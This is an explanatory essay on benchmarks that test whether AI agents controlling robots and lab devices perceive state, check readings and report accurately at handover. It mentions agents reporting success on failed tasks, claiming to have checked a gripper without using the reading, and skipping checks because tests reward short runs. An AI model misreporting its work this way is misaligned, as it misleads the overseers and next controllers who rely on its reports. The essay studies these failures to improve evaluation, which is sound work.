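A model may look at the right moment and still misread what it sees. In *Capek 0.5*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to guide robots and built a test for such misreadings, Capek-StateBench. In its physical track, a model answers questions about an object's state, such as whether a door is open, from an image, a short clip or a few frames. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the open model they started from, answered 65.8% correctly, and their trained version answered 76.8%. Some questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would get about half of those right.

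The second track has 500 examples. The model sees the task so far and estimates what percentage is complete and what should happen next. An estimate loses all credit if it is off by 25 percentage points or more. The score is

(5 × progress score + 4 × next-action score)/9.

If the task is 60% complete and the model answers 70%, its progress score is 1 − 10/25 = 0.6. Its total score is then (5 × 0.6 + 4)/9, or about 78%, if it also chooses the right next action, and 33% if it doesn't. Training raised the average on this track only from 43.8% to 46.2%, so recognising how far a task has progressed seems much harder to improve than recognising the state of one object. This is the more worrying result for a model that takes over a half-finished job.

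Capek-StateBench always supplies the images, so it measures only whether a model can interpret them. It is useful alongside a paired test. If a model recognises a full gripper in nearly every image but still drops the flask in that test, poor image interpretation probably isn't the cause.

The researchers also ran their model on VIGIL, a test with 1,000 episodes in simulated homes. VIGIL scores whether the model achieved the goal and whether it also ended with a correct report. On tasks that involved approaching an object and doing something with it, the original Qwen model achieved the goal in 41.6% of episodes, but it both achieved the goal and reported correctly in only 18.4%. After training, the figures were 47.2% and 28.8%. In more than half of the original model's successes, the next controller would not have received a correct report. Reporting success when the task has failed is more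 dangerous at handback, but these figures don't measure how often that happened.

### Finishing without learning the surroundings

A model can also complete a task with little knowledge of its surroundings. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a method called Task2Quiz. Agents completed 224 tasks in 30 text-based game worlds, then answered 1,967 questions about where things were, how rooms connected, which key fitted which lock, and whether doors and boxes were open or locked.

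A program generates the answers from the game's records and the agent's actions. If the agent never did anything that could have revealed an answer, the program marks that question as unanswerable for that agent. For example, an agent that never tried to open a box can't be expected to know that the box is locked.

| Model, with its full history | Tasks completed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
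| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

The model that completed the fewest tasks did best on the questions. This may be partly because an agent that explores less faces more unanswerable questions and can get credit for recognising them. But the table is still strong evidence against using task completion to measure how well a model knows its surroundings.

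GPT-5.1 correctly answered 62.5% of the questions about where things were, but only 35.9% of those about properties such as whether something was locked. An agent can often see where an object is, but it has to try a lock to learn whether it is locked. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents explore too little because they usually learn to finish tasks in few steps. The test worlds are simple and these models are no longer current, so the percentages probably don't apply to a newer model controlling a microscope. Newer models could easily have the same incentive, though, since a test that rewards short runs also rewards skipping checks.

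Quizzing the model would work well just before it hands back control of a robot arm. The harness could ask what the gripper holds, which jobs are waiting and which settings have changed, then check the answers against its own log.

### Measures from computer-use and robot-use research

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 64 tests of agents that use computers or robots, suggests that few other tests fill these gaps. Fifty-five of the tests explicitly measured how well the agent acted, but only five scored its predictions of what an action would do, and three scored its own judgments of whether an action had worked. Many tests check the outcome with separate software, but the survey doesn't count this because it doesn't show whether the agent knew the outcome.

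The survey proposes measuring two kinds of wrong judgment. A *false acceptance* is a failed action that the agent judges successful, and a *false rejection* is a successful action that it judges a failure. Suppose 20 of 100 grasps fail, and the agent accepts five of the failures and rejects four of the 80 successes. Its judgments are 91% accurate overall, but it has accepted a quarter of the failed grasps, which matters more for a robot carrying flasks.

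Chen and colleagues also propose recording how long each judgment takes, whether the agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and the extra time or actions needed for recovery. If a separate program judges the outcome, they suggest counting the failures that both the program and the agent miss. Two models looking at the same image of a glass door may both mistake the reflection for a table.

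For readings taken before an action, the survey suggests measuring how fresh they are, what it takes to get them, and how often they change a decision. A log can show all of this if it links the agent's question, the reading it took, the answer it received and the decision that followed. The survey notes that measuring how much a reading helped also requires paired trials, a trustworthy simulator or, as in RESCUE, replays from a saved moment.

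### What a good score might mean

A model can do well on a checking test for reasons that won't carry over to ordinary use. If the harness refuses any command based on an old observation, as in the Words to World laboratory, the harness may be keeping the rate of harmful actions low, rather than the model's own checking. The result is still useful if people will use the same harness, but it gives no reason to trust the model with a different one.

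The prompt can also reveal what the model should check. A model that reads "the gripper may already be holding something" will probably look. In the two microscope runs with a jammed walker, the model had been told about the fault, so the runs show what a model can do with that information. Discovering the fault would be harder. In a paired test, the prompt should describe the available readings without indicating which one matters in that trial.

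A paused simulator makes checking free, so the test should also include runs in which the clock keeps going.

A model can also write that it has checked the gripper and then send the command it would have sent anyway. In STALE, systems sometimes retrieved the newer information but still answered from the old. A test should credit the model's statement only if a tool returned the reading and the action depended on it.

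An *ablation*, which changes one part of the test at a time, can separate these explanations. The percentages below are invented to show how to read the results.

| Change to the test | Harmful commands in the hazard version |
|---|---|
| None: optional readings, neutral prompt, running clock | 40% |
| The harness supplies the relevant reading | 15% |
| The prompt warns that the gripper may be full | 20% |
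| The clock stops while the model thinks | 30% |
| The harness refuses to open a full gripper | 40% attempted, 0% carried out |

Supplying the reading cuts the rate of harmful commands from 40% to 15%. The failures it prevents came from the model not checking the reading, and the harness can fix them by sending the reading at pickup. In the remaining 15%, the model had the reading but used it badly, so preventing those commands requires either better interpretation by the model or a refusal in code. A test that included the warning would have shown half the real rate of harmful commands. If the last row didn't count attempted commands, the model would look perfectly safe.

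Another ablation tests whether the reading affects the action. In simulation, researchers can take a trial with an empty gripper and show the model the wrist image from its twin, where the gripper holds a flask. A model that uses the image will move the arm toward the rack instead of parking it. If it still parks the arm, it didn't use the image, even if it wrote that it had checked. Researchers shouldn't try this with a real flask, because the reverse swap, showing an empty gripper when it holds a flask, could lead the model to drop it.

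### What 100 clean trials prove

Suppose a model sends no harmful commands in 100 hazard trials. If its true rate of harmful commands is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3.0%.

The model could therefore still drop the flask in about 3 of every 100 hazardous cases. After *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, an approximation that works well unless *n* is small.

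| Independent hazard trials, none harmful | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

A single harmful command in 100 trials raises the bound to about 4.7%. Ordinary trials don't count toward *n*, because the obvious command does no harm in them. A test with 50 pairs has 100 trials, but the model could drop the flask in only 50 of them. If it never does, the bound is 5.8%.

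The trials also have to be independent. If researchers build ten scenes and run each ten times, a model may do the same thing on every repeat. In the worst case, the hundred trials give no more information than ten, and the bound is 26%. New scenes, objects and wordings add much more information than repeats do.

Multiplying the bound by how often the hazard occurs gives an estimate of the risk in use. If the gripper is unexpectedly full in 2% of pickups, the risk is up to about 3% of 2%, or 6 in 10,000 pickups. A laboratory where a model handles 50 pickups a day could then expect up to about one dropped flask a month. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what is in the flask, and 100 trials without a failure can't rule it out.

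### Parts of pickup and handback that these tests miss

In all of these tests, the model runs the episode from the beginning. The Words to World laboratory varies the starting equipment, and its smart-home task can start with jobs already scheduled, which is a useful step toward a realistic handover. But none of the tests makes the model take over partway through another operator's work, with an unknown object in the gripper and without having seen the earlier steps.

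None of these benchmarks tests whether the model recognises that another controller is still active and refrains from sending commands. They also don't test whether it confirms that it is controlling the right one of two identical arms, or whether it notices a person outside the camera's view. Unmodelled state is hard to include in any benchmark, because designers can only add conditions they have thought of.

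Handback gets even less attention. VIGIL scores the final report, and a strict pass in the laboratory test requires the model to leave the pipette clean. Neither test gives the device and the report to a second controller to see whether that controller can continue. The experiments on weakened restrictions passed notes between models, but only on office tasks without a device.

A laboratory simulator like the one in Words to World could test much of this with modest changes. Researchers could let one model run half of an experiment, save the state, and give a second model control for five commands without the first model's history. A third model would then continue from the second model's report. In half the runs, the first model would leave a problem behind, such as a full pipette or a script that is still submitting jobs. Researchers could then use the experiment's final result to judge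 whether the second model found the problem, dealt with it, and reported it to the third.
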